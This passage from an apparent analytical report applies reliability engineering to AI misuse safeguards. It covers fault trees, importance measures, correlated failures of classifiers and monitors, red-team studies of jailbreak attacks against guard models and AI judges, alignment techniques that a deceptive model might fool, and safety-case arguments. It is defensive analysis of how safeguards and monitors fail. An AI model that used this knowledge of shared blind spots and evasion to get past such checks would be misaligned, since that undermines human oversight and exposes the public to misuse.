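The columns are consistent because the share removed is the Birnbaum value multiplied by the event's probability and divided by Q. Vetting is rarely critical (0.0083) but fails half the time, which gives 0.0083 × 0.5 = 0.00415, or 45% of Q. The classifier is critical far more often (0.138), but the user evades it only one time in fifty, which gives 0.138 × 0.02 = 0.00276, or 30%.

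The Birnbaum measure in effect compares equal absolute changes. Making F one percentage point less likely removes about 17 times as much risk as doing the same for V. But a one-point cut halves the rate at which users evade the classifier, from 2% to 1%, while it lowers vetting's failure rate only from 50% to 49%. Rausand concludes from the Birnbaum measure that, when two components back each other up, engineers should improve the stronger one. This is good advice only if a one-point cut takes about as much effort for a strong component as for a weak one, which is seldom true.

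Vetting has a low RAW for a related reason. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that an event's RAW can never exceed 1 divided by its probability. An event with a probability of 0.5 can't have a RAW above 2, however much the system depends on it. Vetting in the example already admits half of all malicious users, so removing it would raise the risk by only 45%. A low RAW can thus mean that a safeguard has good backup, or that it already fails so often that removing it would add little risk.

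Differences like these are common. *Reliability Importance Analysis*, a guide from the software company PTC, distinguishes several measures by purpose. In its example tree of six events, one event ranks last by Birnbaum importance and third by criticality importance. The ranking also changes over time as the parts age. A classifier's miss rate can change whenever someone publishes a new jailbreak, so an importance ranking for misuse safeguards would need regular recalculation.

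### Choosing a measure for a decision

The share removed is the natural measure for deciding what to improve (RRW always gives the same order). In the example, it ranks exemptions first and vetting second. But it is an upper limit, because it assumes that the event's probability can be cut to zero. Rausand suggests replacing zero with the best value engineers could realistically achieve, and calls the result the credible improvement potential. If stricter vetting could only reduce V from 0.5 to 0.4, it would remove 9% of the risk instead of 45%, making it a much less attractive project than its second place implies.

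RAW is more useful for deciding which safeguards must never lapse. F and G have the same RAW of 15.8 because the classifier stops protecting whether the user evades it or an engineer leaves it off. G accounts for only 15% of the risk because it is rare, but during an outage the user's chance of success is 14%. That is a good reason to check automatically that the classifier is running and to stop the service when it isn't. X has a RAW of 109 because a wrong exemption makes the user's success certain.

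For deciding what to test, Birnbaum is a good starting point. Rausand advises analysts to begin with rough estimates for everything, calculate the Birnbaum values, and then spend most of their time getting better data on the events that score highest. An error of one percentage point in F would shift the calculated risk by 15%, and the same error in V would shift it by less than 1%. Testing the classifier thoroughly is therefore worthwhile even though the user rarely evades it. (The developer may be much less sure of V than of F, in which case a small Birnbaum value isn't enough to excuse it from testing.)

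Since no single measure suits all of these decisions, analysts often report more than one. An NRC study of reactor protection systems has one table of importance values sorted by Fussell-Vesely and another by risk increase. The American nuclear industry's guidance on maintenance, NUMARC 93-01, combines RRW, RAW and the cut sets that make up the top 90% of core damage frequency, according to Laitonen and Niemelä. The choice of measure doesn't always matter much. In a separate report for the NRC, analysts ranked maintenance work by cut sets and by risk reduction, and found similar results with appropriate criteria.

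Nuclear operators also use cut-off values to decide which components count as important. One set of thresholds, in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), puts a component in the high category if it meets any of three conditions:

- its Fussell-Vesely value is above 0.005 (0.5%) and its RAW is above 2;
- its Fussell-Vesely value is above 0.1 (10%);
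- its RAW is above 100.

All six events in the worked example would qualify as high by the second condition alone, so a cut-off that helps engineers sort through a reactor's parts is useless for a tree this small. The committee, which advises the NRC, was also unimpressed by such thresholds, because different operators used different values and nobody knew how the choice related to the actual frequency of accidents.

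The committee also warned that an incomplete analysis distorts the rankings, and gave human performance as an example of what analysts leave out. If the analyst forgets exemptions and keeps the other five events, the share for evading the classifier rises from 30% to 66%. The classifier would then look like the place to spend most of the money, even though exemptions are the larger problem.

### Comparing two investments

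Suppose the developer can do only one of two projects this quarter. The first is a better classifier that users evade a tenth as often, which lowers F from 0.02 to 0.002. The second is a stricter exemption process in which errors are a tenth as common, which lowers X from 0.005 to 0.0005.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards prefers analysts to calculate the effect of a decision on the risk directly, and to fall back on importance measures when they can't easily do so. Here it takes two lines:

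- Better classifier: 0.005 + 0.995 × (0.5 × 0.01198 × 0.28) = 0.00667, a reduction of 27%.
- Stricter exemptions: 0.0005 + 0.9995 × (0.5 × 0.0298 × 0.28) = 0.00467, a reduction of 49%.

The better classifier lowers the user's chance of success from one in 109 to one in 150, and the stricter exemptions lower it to one in 214. The shares in the table give the same answer more quickly. Each project cuts an event's probability by nine tenths, so it cuts the user's chance of success by nine tenths of that event's share. This is 0.9 × 30%, or 27%, for the classifier and 0.9 × 54%, or about 49%, for the exemptions.

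This doesn't yet show that the developer should choose exemptions, because the comparison leaves out cost. PTC points out that ranking by importance assumes that improvements cost the same for every component, and that each further improvement to a component costs the same as the last. Neither assumption is realistic. The first tenfold improvement in a new process may need only a checklist, while the next could need a new team.

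A fairer comparison divides each project's reduction in risk by the effort it takes. On these numbers, the exemption project is better value as long as it takes less than 1.8 times as much effort as the classifier project. If the classifier takes two months of staff time and the exemption process takes six (also invented), the classifier removes about 14% of the original risk per month and the exemption process about 8%. The developer should then start with the classifier, even though exemptions have a higher value on every measure in the table. The calculation should also include burdens on users, since a stricter classifier may block more legitimate biology and a slower exemption process may delay laboratories that need access.

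There is also more than one way to reduce exemption errors. Vrbanić and colleagues compare making a component more reliable with adding a second one behind it. In their simplest example, a system with a single safeguard fails with probability 0.1. Halving the safeguard's failure rate halves the risk but doubles the safeguard's RAW from 10 to 20, because the lower risk depends entirely on that safeguard staying reliable. Adding a backup that fails half the time also halves the risk, but leaves the original safeguard's RAW at 10.

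The developer in the worked example has the same choice. It could train its one reviewer to make a tenth as many mistakes, which would raise X's RAW from 109 to 214, or add a second approver who catches nine errors in ten. Either change would bring the total risk to 0.00467, but with a second approver X's RAW would fall to 22 and X would no longer be a single point of failure. The second approver looks like the better design, provided that they check independently. If both people look at the same forged documents and the second trusts the first, the benefit is much smaller.

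### Recalculating after an improvement

Improving one safeguard changes the apparent importance of all the others. If the developer carries out the exemption project, the share of total risk for vetting rises from 45% to 89%, and the share for evading the classifier rises from 30% to 59%. Both shares rise because the total risk falls while the amount of risk from each stays the same.

Laitonen and Niemelä demonstrate this with a water line that has one pump and one valve. The pipe has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and a Fussell-Vesely value of about 0.1%. Engineers then add a second pump and valve in parallel, which lowers the system's failure probability from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 47,000. The pipe is as reliable as before and its Birnbaum value is still 1, but its Fussell-Vesely value rises to 47% and its RAW rises from about 99 to about 47,000.

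They conclude that analysts tracking a system through a series of changes should plot each event's Birnbaum value against its failure probability, instead of using Fussell-Vesely and RAW together. Once an event's probability is known, either measure nearly determines the other, so the second adds little information. On the Birnbaum plot, an event's point moves only if its own reliability or the protection around it has changed. In the worked example, the exemption project would leave vetting's Birnbaum value at 0.0083 and its failure probability at 0.5, so a safety team could see at once that vetting was no worse than before.

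This seems the better choice for a developer that tracks its safeguards from one model release to the next. A report showing the share for vetting doubling would probably alarm people for no reason. For a single decision, the share removed is easier to explain, and the developer only has to recalculate it before choosing the next project.

### Groups of events

A project often affects several events at once, and adding up their individual shares gives the wrong answer. For example, perfect vetting would remove 45% of the risk and a classifier that nobody could evade would remove 30%, but both together would remove 45%, not 75%. Once vetting is perfect, the only remaining route to failure is a wrong exemption, which the better classifier does not prevent.

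Adding individual shares can also understate the effect of removing events together. The two monitoring events have shares of 29% and 13%, which add up to 42%, but removing both gives a 45% reduction. In some campaigns, monitoring misses the activity and nobody would have acted on an alert anyway. Stopping these campaigns requires fixing both problems, so they count towards the 45% but not towards either individual share.

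The correct method is to set every event in the group to zero together, recalculate Q, and compare it with the original. Bäckström and colleagues note that the share removed extends to groups in this way, while analysts normally define the cut-set form only for individual events. Comparing how much different kinds of safeguard contribute, such as people and procedures versus software, needs this joint calculation.

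Groups matter most when an analyst has divided one large problem into many small ones. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards observed that a group of components can be significant even if none of its members is. Suppose the developer exempts 50 organisations and the analyst enters each exemption as a separate event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a mistake. Each exemption accounts for about 1% of the risk and ranks at the bottom, far below an unanswered alert, but together they account for 54%. RAW would flag the exemptions, because each has a value of about 109. A team that sorted only by share of risk could work down the list for months without reaching the exemptions, its biggest problem.

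## Safeguards that fail together

Every calculation so far assumes that the basic events are statistically independent. That assumption is doubtful for misuse safeguards, because a developer often builds several layers from the same materials. A classifier and a monitoring system share a definition of prohibited uses, and they may also learn from the same examples and start from the same language model, so they are likely to miss the same attacks.

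Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one event or condition makes several components fail together. Sometimes the analyst can identify the cause and draw it in the fault tree, as with the wrongly granted exemption. Often the cause is unknown, and the only sign of it is that two layers miss the same attacks more often than chance would predict. The analyst then needs a way to quantify the dependence itself.

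### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose one layer misses a share p₁ of harmful attempts and another misses a share p₂. For each attempt, a layer scores 1 if it misses and 0 if it doesn't. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average over all harmful attempts is the joint miss rate.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores move together. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore:

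joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the familiar multiplication. A positive ρ means the layers tend to miss the same attempts, and a negative ρ means each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any two layers as long as all three inputs come from the same set of attempts.

Even a small correlation between good layers can greatly increase the rate at which both miss the same attempt. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of attempts. If they are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. With a correlation of 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109, about eleven times as high. For two poor layers that each miss half of all attempts, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate only from 25% to 27.5%. As layers improve, the joint miss rate expected under independence shrinks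 much faster than the amount added by correlation, so dependence accounts for a growing share of the remaining risk.

Correlations are hard to compare across pairs of layers, because ρ can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. Suppose a strong layer misses 1% of attempts and a weak one misses 50%, including every attempt the strong one misses. The weak layer then adds no protection, yet ρ is only 0.10. A low correlation between unequal layers is therefore poor evidence that they back each other up.

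### The beta factor and the limit on added layers

Engineers have a simpler way to describe dependence within a group of similar components. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. A layer with a miss rate of p then has a common part, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p. For n identical layers, the joint miss rate is approximately:

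βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If three layers each let through one attempt in ten, a beta factor of 0.1 gives a combined failure probability of 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, more than ten times the 0.001 found by multiplying the three rates. A fourth layer lowers this only to 0.0101, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from failures common to all the layers.

PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a page of documentation for fault tree software, explains that the beta model assumes the whole group fails whenever the common cause occurs. The model therefore leaves out causes that disable only two of three layers. The alpha model instead has separate probabilities for exactly two failures, exactly three, and so on, but the analyst must estimate more numbers.

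The nuclear industry can estimate beta factors from experience. In a report for the NRC, staff at Idaho National Laboratory describe how they search operators' event and equipment reports for common cause failures and enter them in a database. No comparable public record seems to exist for misuse safeguards, so their beta factors have to come from a few experiments or from judgement.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposal for controlling high-risk AI systems, uses similar reasoning to set a limit on what a developer can certify. Suppose that an event which degrades all the layers has a probability of at most γ. When it doesn't happen, the layers are independent and have miss rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. In the worst case, every layer misses whenever the common event occurs, which gives:

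joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂ε₃…

Adding layers brings the product closer to zero but doesn't change γ, the probability of the common event. If γ is one in 100, the developer can't certify a joint miss rate of one in 1,000 by adding layers, however many it adds, and has to make the common event less likely.

The limit applies to certified risk. The true risk may be lower, because some layers may still catch attacks during the common event, but the developer can't claim a lower risk without further evidence. A new layer that the common event leaves intact isn't subject to the limit and would lower the risk in the usual way.

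If the developer knows nothing about how its layers depend on each other, Eslamimehr's only guarantee is that the layers together miss no more attempts than the best layer would alone. Three layers that each miss one attempt in ten would then count as a single layer. To justify a lower estimate, a developer should estimate γ and the correlations from exercises in which testers attack the system. Eslamimehr also recommends using different vendors, training data and input types for different layers.

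### A shared blind spot in the worked example

The worked example needs one more event, of a kind that the six-event tree left out to stay small. K is a blind spot shared by the classifier and the monitoring system, such as a kind of dangerous work that neither has learned to recognise. Its invented probability is 0.01, meaning that one malicious user in a hundred wants help that falls inside it. The top event becomes:

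(V or X) and (F or G or K or X) and (M or R or K or X)

The minimal cut sets are the same as before, plus {V,K}.

If K occurs, the classifier and monitoring both fail. If K doesn't occur, which has probability 0.99, they both fail with the old probability of 0.0298 × 0.28 = 0.00834. The probability that both fail is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00834 = 0.01826. Including vetting and exemptions, the overall failure probability is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.5 × 0.01826 = 0.0141, or about 1 in 71.

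Without K the figure was 0.0092, or one in 109. K therefore accounts for (0.0141 − 0.0092) / 0.0141 = 35% of the risk. It also changes the share of the risk that would disappear with each of the other events:

| Basic event | Share removed, without K | Share removed, with K |
|---|---|---|
| V: vetting admits the user | 45% | 65% |
| X: wrongly granted exemption | 54% | 35% |
| K: shared blind spot | – | 35% |
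| F: user evades the classifier | 30% | 19% |
| M: monitoring misses the activity | 29% | 19% |
| G: classifier left off | 15% | 10% |
| R: nobody acts on an alert | 13% | 8% |

Vetting now ranks first because it is the only layer that can stop a user whose requests fall inside the blind spot. As before, its share overstates how much risk the developer can remove by improving it. Lowering V from 0.5 to 0.4 would remove 13% of the risk, while making either K or X a tenth as likely would remove 32%.

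Ordinary improvements to the classifier and the monitoring remove a smaller share of the risk when K is included in the tree. A classifier that users evade a tenth as often would remove 17% of the risk, compared with 27% without K. Even if F, G, M and R never happened, the top event would have a probability of 0.00998, which is higher than the total risk the developer calculated before it knew about K.

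The developer could easily overlook K by testing each layer separately. Those tests would show that the classifier fails in 4.0% of campaigns and monitoring in 28.7%. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of 1.1%, but the true rate is 1.8%. Solving the formula for ρ gives a correlation of only 0.08, which many people would dismiss as negligible.

To find K, the developer has to run the same test campaigns past both layers and count the joint failures. In 1,000 campaigns, it would expect about 11 joint failures if the layers were independent and about 18 with the blind spot. A difference that small could be due to chance, so the test would need several thousand campaigns. If someone on the team can guess what the blind spot is, testing that guess directly would take much less work.

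### Measurements on seven safeguards

Many people recommend stacking safeguards, but hardly anyone has measured how often real ones fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did so for seven safeguards around two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, both from 2023. The safeguards were:

- two filters that look for unusual text;
- a guard model, which is an input and output classifier;
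- two probes that read the protected model's internal activity;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- a method that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran automated attacks aimed at 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark and repeated each attack three times. They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

1. whether the same behaviours get past two safeguards when the attacker prepares a different prompt for each;
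2. whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, which is what ρ in the formula refers to;
3. how often an attack succeeds against the assembled stack.

None of these determines the others. For example, an attacker might be able to get the same behaviour past either of two safeguards, but only with prompts that the other would catch.

When the attacker prepared separate prompts, the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 on Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguard, and the successes of different runs had a correlation of 0.62. Only five pairs exceeded this baseline, by 0.026 at most, and the baseline estimate itself varied between 0.56 and 0.66. None of the 15 pairs was distinguishable from the baseline, so their correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

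Much of the correlation seems to arise because some behaviours are easier to obtain from the model than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama 2.

This doesn't make the safeguards independent. If an easy behaviour gets past both, the user has the dangerous help, whatever caused the correlation. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If the problem lies in the underlying model, replacing one safeguard with a different type won't help much, but training the model to resist the easy behaviours might.

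The results for identical prompts show that a correlation can be misleading. Two of the safeguards had a perfect correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of 800 attack prompts, not because they shared a particular blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always running the unprotected model on the same prompts. On Llama 2, this comparison showed that one probe blocked 64% of the attack prompts but made almost no difference, because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway.

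The safeguards blocked fewer attacks together than the separate tests suggested. With the guard model removed, the other six together let 57% of attacks on Vicuna succeed, although only 47% of the behaviours had got past all six in separate tests. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so the other five did add some protection. But none of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

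A stack is guaranteed to be no worse than its best layer only if adding a layer doesn't change how the others work. That condition didn't hold here, because some safeguards altered the prompt or answer that others received. This interaction also increased false alarms. The full stack refused 83% of one set of harmless prompts, although only 60% of them had triggered a refusal from any safeguard running alone. On another set, it refused 398 of 400.

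Nearly all the protection came from the guard model, which lowered the main attack's success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% of the time against the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard isn't useless, since 81% of those attempts still failed, but 78% would have failed without it. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, because attacks on a safeguard got more search than attacks on the bare model. Even so, nobody could have predicted how the guard would do against the second attack from its 3% result against the first.

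Both models are small and more than three years old, every attack used a single prompt instead of a long conversation, and the stack had no human reviewers. A developer therefore can't use the results to determine the correlation between the layers of a current production system.

A newer model wouldn't necessarily improve the experiment, because the method works best on safeguards that fail often. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the main attack succeeded against the unprotected model only about 15% of the time, and estimates of the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, so there were no failures from which to learn which layers would fail together. A developer with strong classifiers would have the same problem.

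### Rules and AI judges

These results also don't show whether safeguards of very different kinds fail more independently. The one safeguard in the stack that used no AI model blocked almost nothing on Vicuna, so it wasn't a useful comparison.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) offers a better one. Yang tested five gates, which check each action an AI agent proposes, such as a command that deletes a database, before it runs. One gate was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were AI judges: GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the gates should have blocked.

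| Pair of gates | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

When one of the two judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. The formula gives a correlation of 0.43 for this pair, and a beta factor of about 0.46 would produce the same joint miss rate. The rules and the judge failed together about as often as the product of their separate miss rates predicts.

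Yang uses such results to calculate how many independent layers with the same average miss rate would produce the measured joint miss rate. Two judges are equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge to about 1.9 to 2.1.

Using another vendor made little difference. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and each pairing of it with another judge was equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.4 layers. A second vendor may therefore be one of the less useful kinds of diversity that Eslamimehr recommends, at least when both vendors supply general-purpose chat models.

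The result for the rules rests on seven joint misses, and a formal test didn't establish independence, so Yang claims only to have detected no dependence. On another team's collection of risky code, where every gate missed most cases, the pairs of rules and judges were about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

A gate that fails independently of its partner can still miss many dangerous actions. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two collections that their developers had used to tune or patch them, and 53% in a third, which covered areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud services. If two gates are independent, one that misses half of all dangerous actions only halves the number that get past the other.

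Yang also tested a package of extra rules for cloud services. The package lowered the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it didn't lower the joint miss rate, because none of the actions it newly caught had got past any group of three judges. In a fault tree that assumed independence, the joint miss rate would also have fallen by a fifth.

The results also depend considerably on how referrals to human review are counted. Instead of allowing or blocking an action, a gate could send it to a person for review. GPT-5.5 did this with 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other gates. Its miss rate is 1.4% if these referrals count as catches, the best by a wide margin, but rises to 9.8%, similar to the other gates, if they count as misses.

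Changing whether escalations counted as catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions. For instance, adding GPT-5.5 to the other three judges caught 21 more actions if escalations counted and 13 more if they didn't. The right choice depends on whether people deal with the escalations. Yang had no data on that, and neither study measured a human layer.

Yang's study is about agents that propose dangerous actions, while the safeguards in the worked example must stop people who ask a model for dangerous help. The study also didn't include attackers who adapted to the gates. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, and might then find one that the judges also miss. We can't use an average correlation over a fixed set of actions to put a limit on how successful such a person could be.

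The value of 0.01 for K is therefore still invented. But the two studies suggest that developers should not assume by default that two layers have zero correlation when both rely on language models, and that they should test the assembled stack with attacks before claiming a joint miss rate for it.

### Whether correlated layers are worth adding

Correlated layers can still help. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer lowers the joint miss rate whenever it catches anything the first one misses. Yang's second judge halved the miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%. This is far above the 1.1% predicted by multiplying the two judges' miss rates, but halving the risk could easily justify adding a second judge.

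The reply is correct, and it answers the question of whether to add a layer, but it doesn't justify multiplying the miss rates in a safety case. It also leaves out false alarms, which were a severe problem in Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack, and the possibility that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere.

The worked example shows how large that difference can be. Suppose the developer adds a fourth layer that catches every attempt outside the shared blind spot and none inside it. The probability of the top event falls from 0.0141 to 0.00998, a reduction of 29%. If the developer instead adds a mediocre layer that misses half of all attempts, independently of everything else, including K, the probability falls to 0.00954, a reduction of 32%. (In both cases, a wrongly granted exemption still switches the new layer off.) The mediocre layer reduces the probability slightly more because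 it protects against the failure that the existing layers share.

This favours layers that work differently over more accurate versions of existing ones. Vetting is an obvious candidate in the worked example because it doesn't depend on recognising dangerous text. A real developer would first have to check whether its own vetting is as independent as the example assumes.

### Shared failures among alignment techniques

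Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same argument to alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system itself behave safely. If ten techniques each have a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances to one that fails less often.

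They compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a system that pretends to be aligned during training. Three techniques that fit easily into current training have almost the same weaknesses:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model gives the ratings;
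- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

All three could fail if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, or if the model generalises dangerously from its training. Dung and Mai therefore argue that relying only on these techniques is very risky.

They find the combination of debate and representation engineering more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive system but would fail if the two colluded. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on a second system, though a model that learned early to deceive might be able to fool it. Both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, as are all but one of the seven techniques.

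Dung and Mai based these ratings on reasoning about the techniques, not on measurements, and call them exploratory. Some are also debatable on the paper's own terms. The table rates iterated amplification, a method in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as free of the risks of deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. More fundamentally, two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasions, so a count of shared weaknesses can't give a value for ρ.

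The argument concerns systems that misbehave on their own, so it applies only partly to misuse. It applies most clearly to the trained refusal layer, which developers commonly produce with feedback of this kind. A developer that trains its model with human ratings and then again with AI ratings shouldn't count the result as two layers in its fault tree unless tests show that the second round catches what the first missed.

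## The claims a misuse safety case depends on

Testing a safeguard produces numbers, such as its miss rate or how many hours testers needed to get past it. To justify releasing a model, a developer has to argue from those numbers to a claim about harm, and that argument can fail even if every test was accurate.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out such an argument for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents the argument as one option. A developer could instead argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, or that society can withstand the misuse.

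The safety case has a top claim and three claims that support it:

- **C0 (top claim):** with its safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise the risk of a given class of large-scale harm above a threshold, T.
- **C1 (threat model):** the assistant can't raise that risk except by helping novices along one specified pathway.
- **C2 (safeguards):** if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that pathway stays below T.
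- **C3 (maintenance):** the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for the whole deployment.

Clymer and colleagues don't specify the unit of T, but suggest expected deaths or financial damage per year. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice's effort counts as an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

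C2 contains most of the detail. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway. A red team, a group of people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and records how many requests each person fulfils over time.

Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer lets red teamers carry on and adds the delay each ban would have caused. A separate team measures this delay by trying to get round the identity checks.

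An "uplift model" then converts the hours into risk. It assumes that safeguards work by making an attempt take longer, so that fewer people persist to the end. The risk in any situation is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without the assistant.

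The red team's results enter through p(t). Suppose that a novice without safeguards in the way would make Q requests per day, and that evading the safeguards for r requests takes a total time of E(r). Then:

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

The novice gets as far as before, but the time spent on evasion is added to the total. In an example with invented numbers, novices make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the novice persists for the time needed and no chance otherwise.

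| Situation | Time needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 months | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2 months | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards that take 4 months to evade | 6 months | 10% | 0.10 |

The uplift is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 successes per year, which is below a threshold of 0.1. But if real attackers need only one month to evade the safeguards, the whole attempt takes three months. If 30% of novices would persist that long, the expected number of successes is 0.30 and the uplift is 0.28, well above the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how well the red team's hours predict the attackers' hours.

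Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If the assistant also encouraged more people to try, or helped them do more damage, a or D would rise and the model would not account for the increase.

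### The one-month response period

Safeguards can weaken after release, when far more people start looking for ways around them. The hypothetical developer therefore adopts three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T, keeps the red team working throughout the deployment, and corrects the deployment within one month if the risk is forecast to exceed T. The correction could be to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, to restrict access.

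The one-month response time is an arbitrary placeholder, and Clymer and colleagues check it with a simulation. Novices start attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Risk then rises gradually, because novices partway through an attempt still need time to finish. With the example's parameters, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

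The developer has only two months to notice a jailbreak, because the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the developer's month to respond begins when it identifies the problem. If a private jailbreak circulated for ten weeks before the red team found it, a response that took the full month would come too late.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts, but a well-publicised one might attract more of them. The approach suits only slow threats. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to an attacker who needed just a few days, and they leave that problem open. This gap is serious for cyberattacks, where a few answers about one software flaw might be enough.

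### Turning the claims into a fault tree

A safety case lists what must go right, so an analyst can get a fault tree by negating it. If C0 depends on C1, C2 and C3 all being true, the argument fails if any of them fails, so the fault tree connects their failures with an OR gate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use the same step in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* to calculate how doubts add up in a different safety case, which argues that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks.

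Applied to the misuse case, it gives this tree:

- The argument doesn't establish C0 (OR gate)
  - Not C1: the assistant can raise the risk above T in some other way
  - Not C2: the safeguards and policies don't keep the risk below T (OR gate)
    - The developer takes more than a month to correct a dangerous deployment
    - The evaluations underestimate the risk (OR gate)
      - The test requests aren't representative
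      - The tested safeguards are stronger than the deployed ones
      - The red team is less able than the attackers
      - The model behaves differently during tests
      - Bans cost attackers less time than the developer thinks
      - The uplift model underestimates the current risk
      - The uplift model underestimates how fast risk would rise if the safeguards collapsed
    - The forecast risk is already above T
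  - Not C3: the safeguards don't stay in place or stop working

The tree has 11 basic events and no AND gates, so each event is a minimal cut set by itself and each claim is a single point of failure for the argument. If a developer is 95% confident in each claim and the doubts are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is only 0.95¹¹, or 57%. To be 95% confident overall, it would need to be about 99.5% confident in every claim.

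Barrett and colleagues found the same in a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, each of which needed 99.3% confidence for the fragment to reach 95%. They think such confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future. They also point out that a more thorough case, with more claims, unfairly gets a lower score.

If several claims share a weakness, the doubts about them overlap, so the argument is less likely to fail than the calculation suggests. If all 11 claims would be either right together or wrong together, the developer's confidence would be 95% instead of 57%. Dependence between layers has the opposite effect and makes the stack weaker.

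Importance measures are of limited use in this tree. Risk achievement worth is the same for every claim, since the argument fails if any one of them fails. The share removed only ranks the claims by how doubtful they are. Barrett and colleagues recommend also considering how much work it would take to settle each doubt, so that a team starts with doubts that are likely to be justified and easy to check.

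A developer can also add an AND gate by supporting a claim with two different arguments. If the arguments are independent and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

### A failed argument and a failed system

The top event of this tree is "the argument doesn't establish C0". It can't be "someone causes large-scale harm", because a false claim removes the developer's justification without necessarily causing any harm. For example, if it turns out that the red team didn't try hard enough, the safeguards are as strong as they were before, but the developer no longer knows how strong they are.

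In the worked example, the developer calculated that a determined malicious user had a 0.002 chance of success, assuming that every user has to get past the classifier. Wrongly exempted users don't, so the argument fails. The full tree gives a probability of 0.00915, so about 99 in 100 such users still fail. The developer's top claim would be false if its threshold were 0.005, but with a threshold of 0.01 it would happen to be true even though the argument for it failed.

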